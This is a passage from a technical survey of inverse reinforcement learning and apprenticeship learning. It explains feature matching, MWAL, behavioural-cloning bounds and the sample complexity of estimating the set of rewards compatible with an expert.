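2. Choose the weights, within fixed bounds, that make the expert look as much better as possible than all the rivals on the list.
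3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for those weights.
4. Add that policy to the list and return to step 2, stopping after a large number of rounds.

In step 2 the observer maximises the sum of p(w·μ_E − w·μ_j) over the rivals j. The function p leaves a positive gap unchanged and multiplies a negative gap by some factor greater than 1. Suppose one set of weights puts the expert 5 ahead of one rival and 3 behind another, and a second set puts it 0.5 ahead of both. The plain sums are 2 and 1, so without the penalty the observer would choose the first set. If negative gaps count double, the scores become −1 and 1, and the observer chooses the second set, under which the expert beats both rivals. Requiring the expert to beat every rival could leave no solution, since sampling noise or a poor choice of features can make a rival look better under every set of weights.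 With the penalty, the problem can still be solved as a linear programme, because p(x) is the smaller of two linear functions of x.

In the four-state example, let the features indicate s1, s2 and s3, with weights x, y and z. With γ = 0.5, the expert that goes straight from s0 to s1 has feature expectations (1, 0, 0). A rival that goes through s2 to s1 has (½, ½, 0), and one that goes through s2 to s3 has (0, ½, ½). If the random first rival goes to s3, the gap is x − ½y − ½z, and with weights between 0 and 1 the programme returns (1, 0, 0). If it goes through s2 to s1, the gap is ½x − ½y, so x = 1 and y = 0, but z can be anything. Going straight to s1 is optimal from s0 whatever the value of z. The next rival therefore behaves like the expert and its gap is zero for all weights, so later rounds never correct z.

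Ng and Russell tested the algorithm on a continuous version of a 5 × 5 grid. The state was a point in the unit square, and each action moved the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus noise. The true reward was 1 in the corner where both coordinates lie between 0.8 and 1, and 0 elsewhere, and reaching the corner did not end the run. The features were two-dimensional Gaussian bumps, whose weighted sums can approximate a sharp-edged square but not match it exactly. The algorithm produced reasonable solutions despite this slight mismatch, but the problem was small, the expert was optimal, and the procedure comes with no bound on how many runs it needs. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), this version is not very practical or efficient, though it is an important first step.

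### Performing as well as the expert

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) made a guarantee possible by dropping the goal of finding the true weights. The learner only has to perform about as well as the expert under the true reward, whatever that reward is. The paper assumes that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. The expert may try to maximise this reward and fail.

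Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations μ(π) are close to the expert's. For any weights w, the difference in value is

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length and the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The length of w is at most the sum of its absolute entries, which is at most 1. If the two columns of feature expectations are within ε of each other, the values are therefore within ε too. The inequality holds for every permitted w at once, so it holds for the true one, and the learner never needs to know which one that is.

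To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng also keep a list of policies to compare with the expert, but they maximise the smallest gap between the expert's value and a listed policy's value, rather than the sum of the gaps. In each round, the algorithm picks the reward weights w, of length at most 1, that make the smallest gap as large as possible. It stops if that gap is at most ε, and otherwise adds the optimal policy for w to the list. Choosing w is a quadratic programme rather than a linear one because of the limit on length, and it is the same problem as separating two sets of points with a support vector machine. A simpler *projection* version replaces the quadratic programme with a short geometric update.

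When the algorithm stops, for each possible w, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert, but which policy does so may depend on w. A person can inspect the candidates and choose one, and Abbeel and Ng show that k + 1 candidates are always enough. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. In the four-state example, the soft-optimal expert has feature expectations of about (0.80, 0.17, 0.03), which no single deterministic policy has. A learner matches them by going straight to s1 with probability 2/3, through s2 to s1 with probability 4/15, and through s2 to s3 with probability 1/15.

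Even a perfect match constrains the weights very little. The deterministic expert above has feature expectations (1, 0, 0), and so does a learner that also goes straight to s1. The two therefore have equal value under the weights (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.1, 0.8), and even (0, 1, 0), where both do as badly as possible. Matching alone doesn't exclude rewards that the expert's choice at s0 rules out.

The weights the algorithm used along the way don't reliably reveal the expert's reward either. In the first round, w points from the initial policy's feature expectations towards the expert's. If the initial policy goes through s2 to s3, w is proportional to (1, −½, −½), and if it goes through s2 to s1, w is proportional to (1, −1, 0). In both cases the next policy goes straight to s1 and the algorithm stops with a perfect match. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weights are (1, 0, 0) in the first case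 and (1, 0, 0.5) in the second, though the cases differ only in their arbitrary starting policy. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. Maximum entropy methods later added a rule for choosing among policies that match the expert's feature expectations.

### How many runs, and how long

The learner has only an estimate of μ_E, from m independent runs. The discounted total of one feature over one run lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a number between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m such numbers differs from its expectation by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). By the *union bound*, the probability that this happens for at least one of the k features is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, 2k exp(−2τ²m).

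It remains to choose τ. Abbeel and Ng allow half of ε for the estimate and half for the algorithm's stopping rule. A column of k numbers, each off by at most ε/(2√k), is off by at most ε/2 in length. After rescaling, this means τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Setting 2k exp(−2τ²m) equal to the permitted failure probability δ and solving for m gives the published bound:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ).

Suppose there are 64 features, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so an ε of 10 allows the learner to fall short by a tenth of that. The bound is then 2 × 64/0.1² × log 2,560, or about 100,000 runs. Halving ε quadruples the number, but lowering δ to 0.005 adds only about 29,000. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states. Missing a state in the sampled runs has little effect on the estimated average, because whatever the expert would have done there has little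 weight in μ_E.

Real runs are also finite. If the observer cuts them off after H steps, the missing part of each feature's total is at most γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1 − γ). To keep this below ε, H must be at least log(ε(1 − γ))/log γ. In the example above that is 230 steps, and the error from cutting there could be as large as the full 10 allowed. Reducing it to 1 takes 459 steps. Longer runs reduce this error, but more runs do not. Since no feature is negative, the cut makes the expert's totals too low, so an observer who simulates the rivals for longer will underestimate the expert's features relative to theirs.

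If the true reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the features, neither kind of extra data helps. Abbeel and Ng state that the learner's loss grows in proportion to the largest misfit in any state. The constant of proportionality can be large because the misfit can recur at every step. With γ = 0.99, a misfit of 0.01 per step can change each policy's value by 1, and so can change the difference in value between learner and expert by 2.

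### A gridworld and five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer runs than the bound. They used a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 blocks of 16 × 16 cells, with one feature for each block. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of its moves went in a random direction instead of the chosen one. Each block had a reward of zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random positive reward. The expert was optimal, and γ was 0.99.

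Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each block, based on either the expert's action frequencies there or its most common action. Over 20 random grids, Abbeel and Ng's method needed only a few runs to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than the alternatives. The block rules never reached that level, however much data was used, because the best direction varies within a block. Specifying in advance which blocks had rewards further reduced the number of runs their method needed.

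This supports the idea that a reward can be a much shorter description than a policy. Here the reward has 64 weights, while a policy specifies an action for each of 16,384 cells. The comparison also favoured the method because the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features, and because the method could compute optimal policies from the known dynamics, which the copying methods did not use.

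The driving experiment had no true reward to check against. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a highway where it was faster than all the other cars. The 15 features covered the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked a policy from the list by inspection. The table shows some of the results, with feature expectations scaled to show shares of driving time.

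| Style | Collisions, driver | Collisions, learner | Right lane, driver | Right lane, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, swerving off-road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
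| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

The learner reproduced every style, though not exactly. For example, the nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and its imitator 32 per cent. The weights on collisions have the expected signs, and the weight is close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about them. It also guarantees little about the driving, because Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful bound for a single recording (m = 1).

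### The apprentice against an adversary

A learner whose value is within ε of the expert's under every reward can't be more than ε better than the expert under the true reward, so matching the expert also means matching its faults. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) removed this limit by assuming that the observer knows the sign of each feature's weight in the reward. They define each feature so that more of it is never worse, which makes the weights non-negative, and scale the weights to sum to 1.

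They treat the problem as a zero-sum game between an apprentice, who chooses a mixture ψ of policies, and an adversary, who chooses the weights to make the apprentice look as bad as possible relative to the expert. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of the two choices doesn't affect this value. If the adversary chooses first, the apprentice can reply with an optimal policy for the chosen weights, which is at least as good as the expert's under those weights. So v* is never negative, and the apprentice has a mixture that does at least as well as the expert under every permitted reward. If some mixture beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive.

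Their algorithm, MWAL, plays the game over T rounds, starting with equal weights. In each round it computes an optimal policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's, and multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller where the policy did better relative to the expert. Features on which the policy lags behind the expert therefore gain relative weight in the next round. At the end, the apprentice picks one of the T policies uniformly at random.

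MWAL mainly saves computation. It needs a number of rounds proportional to log k, while the published bound for the projection algorithm is proportional to k log(k/(ε(1 − γ))). In the earlier example with ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, increasing the number of features from 64 to 6,400 roughly doubles the rounds for MWAL and multiplies the projection algorithm's bound by about 170. This difference matters in practice because each round involves solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

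The number of expert runs also depends less on k:

m ≥ (2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ),

where ε′ is at most a third of what remains of ε after subtracting the other errors, including truncation and misfit. With 64 features and no other errors, this gives about 14,000 runs, compared with 100,000. The factor k in Abbeel and Ng's bound came from adding up errors across features to get a length. If the weights sum to 1, though, the error in the expert's value is a weighted average of the errors in its features, and so is no larger than the worst of them. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis applies to the projection algorithm, and for that reason they claim no improvement in the amount of data.

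Both algorithms were tested in a driving simulator with three features: speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. One expert drove fast, was indifferent to collisions and hit 1.1 cars per second. The projection algorithm matched that collision rate, while MWAL drove just as fast but hit 0.5 cars per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and kept leaving the road. The projection algorithm reproduced all of this behaviour, but MWAL drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

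MWAL reached the same speed and the same zero rates when it had no expert data. The improvement over the bad expert therefore came from the feature signs the designers had chosen, and the recordings made no visible contribution. When the signs are in doubt, Syed and Schapire recommend including each feature together with its negative. This doubles the number of features and forces v* to zero, so the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert.

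Both methods assume known dynamics. Syed and Schapire sketch a version that estimates the dynamics from the expert's own runs and treats every rarely seen move as leading to a dead end. The number of runs required then includes a factor of the number of states cubed, about 4.4 trillion for the 128 × 128 grid. Features don't reduce this factor because they simplify the description of the reward, not that of the environment.

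### Imitation without features

An observer who has no features and doesn't know the dynamics can still copy the expert's action wherever a recording shows it. This is called behavioural cloning, and its main difficulty is states that the recordings never visit. A state that the expert reaches in 1 per cent of its runs has about a 5 per cent chance of being absent from 300 of them. An environment may have thousands of such states, so any sample will miss some of them. The *missing mass* is the total probability of the states missing from the sample.

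Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) built their analysis on this quantity in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They consider runs of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a policy that may change from step to step. Fix one step, and let p be the probability that the expert is in state s at that step. N runs all miss s with probability (1 − p)^N, so s contributes p(1 − p)^N to the expected missing mass. This product is small when p is large, because the sample almost certainly contains s, and also when p is tiny, because the expert is rarely in s. It peaks at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is below 4/(9N). Summing over states gives an expected missing mass of at most 4|S|/(9N) at each step, where |S| is the number of states.

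With 300 runs, a state of probability 0.01 contributes about 0.0005, one of probability 1/301 contributes 0.0012, and one of probability one in a million contributes at most a millionth. The rarest states are therefore almost harmless to someone who wants to imitate the expert in its usual conditions, although they required the most expert data in Lazzati and colleagues' bounds.

A policy cloned from a deterministic expert can make mistakes only in states missing from the sampled trajectories. But one mistake may take the learner to a state the expert never visited, and it may then earn no reward for the rest of the run. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each of H steps, and each mistake reduces the return by up to H, the expected loss is at most εH². Replacing ε with the missing mass gives a bound of order |S|H²/N. By this bound, with 100 states and 50 steps, it takes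 about 22,000 runs to keep the expected loss below 5, a tenth of the maximum return.

No other method can do better in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with an environment in which nearly every state has probability 1/(N + 1), the value at which missing mass is greatest. After the expert's action, the environment draws the next state afresh from the same distribution. Any other action leads to a state with no reward and no way out. In an unseen state, the learner cannot tell which action the expert would take. Questioning the expert while acting, as in the interactive algorithm DAgger, doesn't help, because a learner that departs from the expert's action gets stuck in the state with no reward and learns nothing useful for the rest of the run.

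Rajaraman and colleagues show that the loss from imitating an expert that chooses its actions at random is at most of order |S|H² log(N)/N, with no dependence on the number of actions, even though estimating the expert's action probabilities takes many visits to each state. Their learner uses the observed action frequencies. Averaged over data sets, it earns the same reward as a learner that repeats, in each state, the first action recorded there. That first action is a draw from the expert's policy, so it is as good as the expert's on average. Good imitation therefore doesn't require good estimates of the expert's probabilities, although inferring differences in Q-value from the odds does.

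Knowing the dynamics reduces the loss. The Mimic-MD algorithm splits the recordings in two and copies the expert in every state that appears in one half. Among the policies that do this, it selects the one whose frequencies of states and actions are closest to those in the other half, counting only runs that reach other states. For a deterministic expert, the expected loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N, an improvement by a factor of √H, or about 7 when H is 50. Maximum likelihood can't make this selection, because every policy that copies the expert in the recorded states fits the recordings equally well, whatever it does in other states.

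These bounds also show how much the feature assumption helps. On the 128 × 128 grid with runs of 230 steps, limiting the loss to a tenth of the greatest return takes about 17 million runs under the cloning bound and about 100,000 under Abbeel and Ng's. The comparison is rough, because only one setting discounts rewards and Abbeel and Ng's learner also knows the dynamics. The advantage shrinks as the required accuracy increases, since a tenfold smaller loss takes a hundred times as many runs with feature averages but only ten times as many with cloning. Feature averages still have sampling error after many runs, whereas a single observation reveals a deterministic expert's action in a state.

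Rajaraman and colleagues proved only that the loss with known dynamics must be at least of order |S|H/N, a factor of √H below what Mimic-MD achieves. Several of them returned to the effect of run length in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) concerns imitation under misspecification, where the expert's policy is not among those available to the learner. Missing mass doesn't capture the resulting error, since the learner may be unable to represent the expert's behaviour even after seeing it in every state.

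## Estimating the set of compatible rewards from finite data

Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded runs and Abbeel and Ng's method both return particular reward weights, which depend partly on a convention or an arbitrary starting policy. An observer can instead estimate the whole feasible set of rewards, preserving the ambiguity, and choose one later, once it is clear what the reward will be used for. The statistical question is then how much data it takes to bring the estimated set close to the true one.

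### The distance between two sets

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure closeness by the *Hausdorff distance*. They consider runs of H steps and rewards between −1 and 1. The distance d between two individual rewards is the largest difference between them at any state, action and step. If C is the true set of compatible rewards and Ĉ the estimate, the distance between the sets is

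D(C, Ĉ) = max{ max over r in C of min over r̂ in Ĉ of d(r, r̂), max over r̂ in Ĉ of min over r in C of d(r, r̂) }.

This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other set. Both directions are necessary. If we measured only from the estimated set to the compatible set, an estimate containing only the all-zero reward would have zero error, because that reward is always compatible, but it would miss all the others. Measuring only in the other direction would give zero error to an estimate containing every possible reward, which is just as useless.

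In the four-state example, the full policy is compatible with the rewards where x ≥ y and x ≥ z, and a single run of the deterministic expert is also compatible with some where z > x. The first set lies inside the second, so the Hausdorff distance between them depends only on the additional rewards. The additional reward furthest from the smaller set is (0.5, 0, 1), and the nearest point in that set is (0.75, 0, 0.75). The Hausdorff distance is therefore 0.25, and recording more runs of the same expert would not reduce it.

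An algorithm is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, for this problem if

P(D(C, Ĉ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every environment and every expert. Its sample complexity is the number of samples it has collected when it stops.

An error of ε in the reward can add up over the H steps of a run. If two rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, the return of any policy differs by at most Hε between them, so a policy that is optimal for one loses at most 2Hε under the other. With H = 50 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1, and the greatest possible return is 50. The guarantee ensures only that the estimated set contains a good match for each compatible reward. The observer doesn't know which reward in the set matches the expert's actual reward, and Metelli and colleagues leave open what the guarantee implies for a single reward selected by a rule such as maximum margin or maximum entropy.

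### Errors in the dynamics and errors in the policy

The analysis rests on an explicit formula for the feasible set from *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues. In its version for runs of H steps, a reward is compatible exactly when it has the form

r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s,a)·1[the expert never takes a in s at step h],

where V is some function of state and step, A is never negative, and the indicator 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula is the counterpart, for an exactly optimal expert, of the one Cao and colleagues gave for a soft-optimal expert. V is free, as f was before. The log-probabilities have gone, and in their place is an unknown amount A by which an avoided action may be worse.

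The formula separates two sources of error. Take any compatible reward, keep its V and A, and replace the true dynamics and policy with the estimates. The result is compatible with the estimated problem, and it differs from the original reward by at most

A_h(s,a) × (1 if the estimate is wrong about whether the expert ever takes a) + |E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − Ê[V_{h+1}(s′)]|,

where Ê uses the estimated transition probabilities. The first term comes from the expert's policy and the second from the dynamics.

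In the 2021 analysis, the new reward could fall outside the permitted range from −1 to 1, and so outside the estimated set. Let ρ be the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of H − h + 1 times the sum of the policy error, which is 0 or 1, and the total absolute error in the next-state probabilities. The new reward differs from the old one by at most ρ. Dividing the new reward by 1 + ρ brings it back into range and keeps it compatible. Together, the two steps change the reward by at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), the bound Metelli and colleagues prove for the Hausdorff distance. With H = 10, a total error of 0.02 in the probabilities at the first step gives ρ = 0.2 and a bound of 1/3.

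Errors in the estimated dynamics shrink gradually as data accumulate, but the error from missing one of the expert's actions remains in full until that action is sampled. Suppose the expert sometimes takes each of two actions in some state, and both lead to the same next state. An exactly optimal expert does this only if the two actions have equal rewards. If the sample contains only one of them, the estimated set includes a reward of 1 for the observed action and −1 for the other. The nearest truly compatible reward gives 0 to both, so the estimated and true sets are at least 1 apart.

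### What each factor in the bound is for

Metelli and colleagues give the observer a *generative model*. The observer names any state, action and step, and receives a random next state and an action drawn from the expert's policy in the named state. They prove that every PAC algorithm needs, in some environment, an expected number of samples of order at least

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This holds even if the observer already knows the expert's policy, so it is entirely the cost of learning where actions lead.

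The factors H, S and A count the combinations of step, state and action, each of which has its own next-state probabilities. If the dynamics are the same at every step, one factor of H disappears and the bound starts with H²SA. The remaining factor, H²/ε², comes from sampling noise. An error in a transition probability can affect the rewards of all later steps, so the observer must estimate the probabilities to within an error of order ε/H. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of this error.

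The S inside the brackets arises only when estimating a whole set. If V were a fixed function with values between 0 and 1, its average over 100 sampled next states would have a standard error of at most 0.05, regardless of the number of states. But the Hausdorff distance depends on every compatible reward, and so on every V, including those whose sample averages are least accurate. Suppose an action leads to 1,000 states with equal probability and the observer has 100 samples. Let V be 1 in the sampled states and 0 elsewhere. Its sample average is 1, but its true expectation is at most 0.1. To rule out such errors, the observer has to learn the whole next-state distribution, which takes a number of samples proportional to S. Earlier work avoided this requirement by comparing the sets only at a pair of reference rewards fixed in advance. According to Metelli and colleagues, the 2021 paper's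 sample complexity under that easier criterion was of order γ²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), up to logarithmic factors, in the discounted setting.

The proof uses one family of hard environments for each term in the brackets. For the log(1/δ) term, every action in some state leads to a good or a bad absorbing state with equal probability, except for one action that makes the good state slightly more likely. The expert takes a different action, so a compatible reward has to make up for the expert's lower chance of reaching the good state. The observer must therefore find the exceptional action among the A available. For the S term, the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability, and every other action makes half of them slightly more likely and half slightly less. The observer has to tell the possible patterns apart, and their number grows exponentially with the number of next states.

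A simple algorithm, UniformSampling-IRL, achieves this rate. It samples every combination of state, action and step once, updates its estimates, computes a confidence width for each combination, and repeats until the largest width is below ε. It needs no exploration strategy because the generative model lets it sample from any state directly.

Metelli and colleagues describe the upper and lower bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which refers to their growth rates. For 10 states, 2 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, their lower bound is about 14,500 samples and their upper bound is about 3.6 billion. Most of the gap comes from constants, and the bounds don't determine where in this range a typical problem of this size falls.

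### Querying a state and waiting for it

A generative model gives an observer far more than a set of trajectories does. In the four-state example, an observer with such a model learns what the expert would do in s2 from the first query, although no recording contains this information. For a human driver, having such a model would mean being able to place her in any traffic situation, including those she avoids, and see what she does. Even an observer who can run experiments in the environment has much more limited access if every run must begin from the usual starting states. If the policy most likely to reach a state does so in one run out of 10,000, then collecting 1,000 samples from that state takes about 10 million runs.

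Metelli and colleagues say that their lower bound extends to an observer who interacts through trajectories, but that the accuracy requirement must then change. Nobody can guarantee a small error at every state if some states are almost unreachable. The natural replacement weights the error in each state by the probability of visiting it, under whichever policy makes the total error largest. An observer who has only recordings cannot choose the actions either, which is why the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets are needed to bracket the true set when coverage is incomplete.

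With a generative model, the observer can also learn a deterministic expert's policy by querying each state and step once. This takes HS queries, or S if the policy is the same at every step.

An expert that randomises is harder to learn from. An exactly optimal expert randomises only among equally good actions, so the observer needs to know which actions have positive probability, but not how large the probabilities are. If the expert takes an action 5 per cent of the time, the observer needs 90 queries to bring the chance of missing it below 1 per cent. Metelli and colleagues assume that every action the expert takes has probability at least π_min, and prove that the observer needs a number of queries of order at least

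SH log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)).

As π_min approaches zero, this number goes to infinity. Without some known minimum, the problem is not learnable, because an action missing from the sample may be either rare or never taken.

The results in this section depend on the expert being exactly optimal. The soft-optimal expert in the four-state example chooses s1 with probability 4/5 and s3 with probability 1/5. An observer who assumes this expert is exactly optimal will infer that both choices are optimal and wrongly conclude that x = z. More data will make the observer more confident in this conclusion.

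### When rewards belong to states

The guarantees above apply to rewards that may depend on the action, and this condition matters. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good state with probability ½ + ε/4 and to a bad state otherwise, while the alternative action leads to each with probability ½. A reward of 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state is compatible. But if sampling error makes the estimated probability ½ − ε/4, the expert's action looks slightly worse than the alternative, and the reward drops out of the estimated set.

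If the reward may depend on the action, raising the reward for the expert's action by ε/4 and lowering the other by ε/4 repairs this. If the reward depends only on the state, the bad state's reward must be at least as high as the good one's. The nearest such reward is 0 in both states, at a distance of 1, however small ε is. Metelli and colleagues give this example, and others for rewards that must stay the same at every step or must give the expert a minimum margin. So their guarantee doesn't carry over to the state rewards that Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Syed and Schapire used.

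The example is difficult because the two actions do almost the same thing. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exclude such cases by assumption and seek a single reward rather than the whole set. This reward is defined on states and must make the expert's policy optimal in the true environment. They assume that policy is fully known and estimate only the transition probabilities.

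For each state i and alternative action a, let F_ai be row i of the matrix (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ from Ng and Russell's theorem. A reward R is compatible when F_ai·R ≥ 0 for all of them. The problem is *β-strictly separable* if some reward R*, whose absolute values sum to 1, satisfies

F_ai·R* ≥ β > 0 for every state i and every alternative a.

Each one-step deviation then reduces the agent's expected return by at least γβ. If we count only the two states of the four-state example where the agent has a choice, β is 1, and the reward (1, 0, 0) achieves it. If the other move at s2 instead led to s3 only 1% of the time and otherwise to s1, β would be 0.02, because a deviation there would rarely make a difference. If every compatible reward leaves the expert indifferent between actions in some state, no β > 0 exists. No finite sample is then enough, since even the slightest error in the estimates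 can turn the tie into a preference for the wrong action.

Their method finds the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies F̂_ai·R ≥ 1 for all i and a, where F̂ is the estimate of F. If each entry of F̂ is within η of the truth, R*/(β − η) satisfies these constraints, so the solution R̂ has size at most 1/(β − η). In the true environment, F_ai·R̂ is therefore at least 1 − η/(β − η), which is not negative as long as η ≤ β/2. A sample large enough to estimate F to within β/2 is thus enough to find a correct reward. With n states and k actions, Komanduru and Honorio show that this takes at most

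m = (64/(αβ²)) · (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ)

samples, if the agent can reach every state from the starting state in one step with probability at least α.

Komanduru and Honorio summarise the bound as n² log(nk), but α and β also depend on n. In their proof, a single action has to reach each of the n states with probability at least α, so α can't exceed 1/n, and the bound grows at least as fast as n³. In practice an observer won't know β, so they also offer a check that doesn't require it. With high probability, R̂ is correct if its size is well below 1/η, where η now stands for the error that the sample size guarantees.

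They tested the method on 30 random environments with 5 states and 5 actions, and 30 with 7 of each, all with γ = 0.1. It succeeded in almost every trial once the sample size reached the order given by the theory, n² log(nk)/β². Ng and Russell's linear programme, given the same estimates, often returned a reward for which the expert's policy was not optimal. However, with 7 states and β ≈ 0.0032, n² log(nk)/β² is about 19 million, even though an agent with γ = 0.1 gives little weight to future rewards.

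Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs. They construct n environments with two actions each. One action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other has slightly different transition probabilities. Each environment has its own reward, which makes the expert's policy optimal in that environment and in none of the others. The observer knows the policy and must identify the environment from a recorded trajectory, which is equally likely to start in any state. They show that any method fails at least half the time unless the number of samples is of order n log n.

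In this construction, the separation β shrinks roughly as n^(−3/2), so their upper bound grows roughly as n⁶. For 100 states, the lower bound is only 47 samples. Komanduru and Honorio also derive a second bound of order log n/(n²β²), which is about 370 samples for the 7-state simulations. All five methods they tried in those simulations succeeded less than half the time near that number and began to improve only well above it. These results are consistent with the bound, but also with a much higher one. Metelli and colleagues note that this analysis concerns picking out one reward from a finite collection and doesn't measure how accurately the feasible set can be recovered.

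### Continuous states

If the state is a real number, such as a position on a road, the observer cannot estimate the transition probabilities as a finite table. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021), Dexter, Bello and Honorio extend the 2019 method to states between −1 and 1. They again assume that the observer knows the policy and can sample one step from any state.

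They write the density of the next state as a sum of products of basis functions, such as sines and cosines:

P_a(s′|s) = Σ φ_i(s′) Z_ij φ_j(s).

For each action, a matrix of coefficients Z then replaces the transition table. Because the basis functions are orthonormal, the observer can estimate Z_ij by drawing states uniformly, sampling one step from each, and averaging 2φ_i(s′)φ_j(s). The observer estimates only the first k rows and columns and sets the rest to zero. The reward is a weighted sum of the same basis functions. The observer solves a linear programme for the smallest weights that make the expert's action better by at least 1 at every point of a grid. A bound on how quickly this advantage can change covers the states between grid points.

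The number of samples is of order k² log(k/δ)/(β − cρ)², where c is the grid spacing and ρ is now the bound on the rate of change. The truncation size k replaces the number of states. For transition densities that are smooth enough, Dexter and colleagues show that a modest k suffices, and that the total is of order log(1/(βδ))/β³. Smoothness therefore limits the number of samples needed, as a small number of states did before. It helps less in higher dimensions, where the number of samples generally grows exponentially with the dimension unless the environment splits into parts that evolve independently.

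They simulated random problems with polynomial transition densities, three actions and γ = 0.7. The error in the estimated coefficients stayed below the theoretical limit for k of 5, 15 and 25. When they varied k and the number of samples n, log(1/δ), where δ is the observed failure rate, rose linearly with n/k², as the theory predicts. Problems with a smaller β needed more samples. The theorem requires the absolute values in each row of the coefficient matrices to sum to less than 1/(2γ), which is 0.71 here, but the test with varying k used matrices with a bound of 1.45. The agreement suggests that the scaling holds beyond the cases the theorem covers.

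### Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) gives algorithms for recorded data and for an observer who can explore. In both settings, the number of samples and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, and lower bounds show that the number of samples is close to the minimum possible.

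In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study an observer who has a fixed set of expert runs and can explore the environment from its usual starting states. For a version of the inverse problem described below, they prove that exploration requires at least on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² runs. They prove the same lower bound for *reward-free exploration*, in which an agent explores before learning its reward and must be able to plan well for any reward it might receive.

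The two problems are alike because judging a candidate reward requires knowing the best return possible under it, and any reward may be a candidate. An agent that knows its reward from the start can avoid the S in the brackets. In the worst case, the inverse problem is therefore up to a factor of order S harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, and about as hard as preparing for every reward at once.

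### Scoring rewards in large state spaces

A factor of S² is impractical when there are millions of states. Abbeel and Ng avoided dependence on the number of states by using features. Lazzati and colleagues show that features do not remove this dependence when estimating the feasible set in *linear* Markov decision processes, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. The number of expert samples must still grow in proportion to S, even if the expert is deterministic and the observer can query it in any state.

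For example, suppose a run lasts one step and starts in one of 1,000 equally likely states. Each state offers two actions, with feature values 1 and −1, and the reward is θ times the feature, with θ between −1 and 1. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, every θ from 0 to 1 is compatible. If it takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 is compatible, because any other θ would make the same action better in every state. The two feasible sets are a distance of 1 apart. To find out which is correct, the observer has to look for one exceptional state among 1,000, and having only one feature doesn't make the search easier.

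The difficulty disappears if the observer already knows the expert's policy and support. For that case, Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² runs, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. Komanduru and Honorio, and Dexter and colleagues, also assume a known policy, which removes a large part of the problem. A practical problem remains because the feasible set usually contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can list them all.

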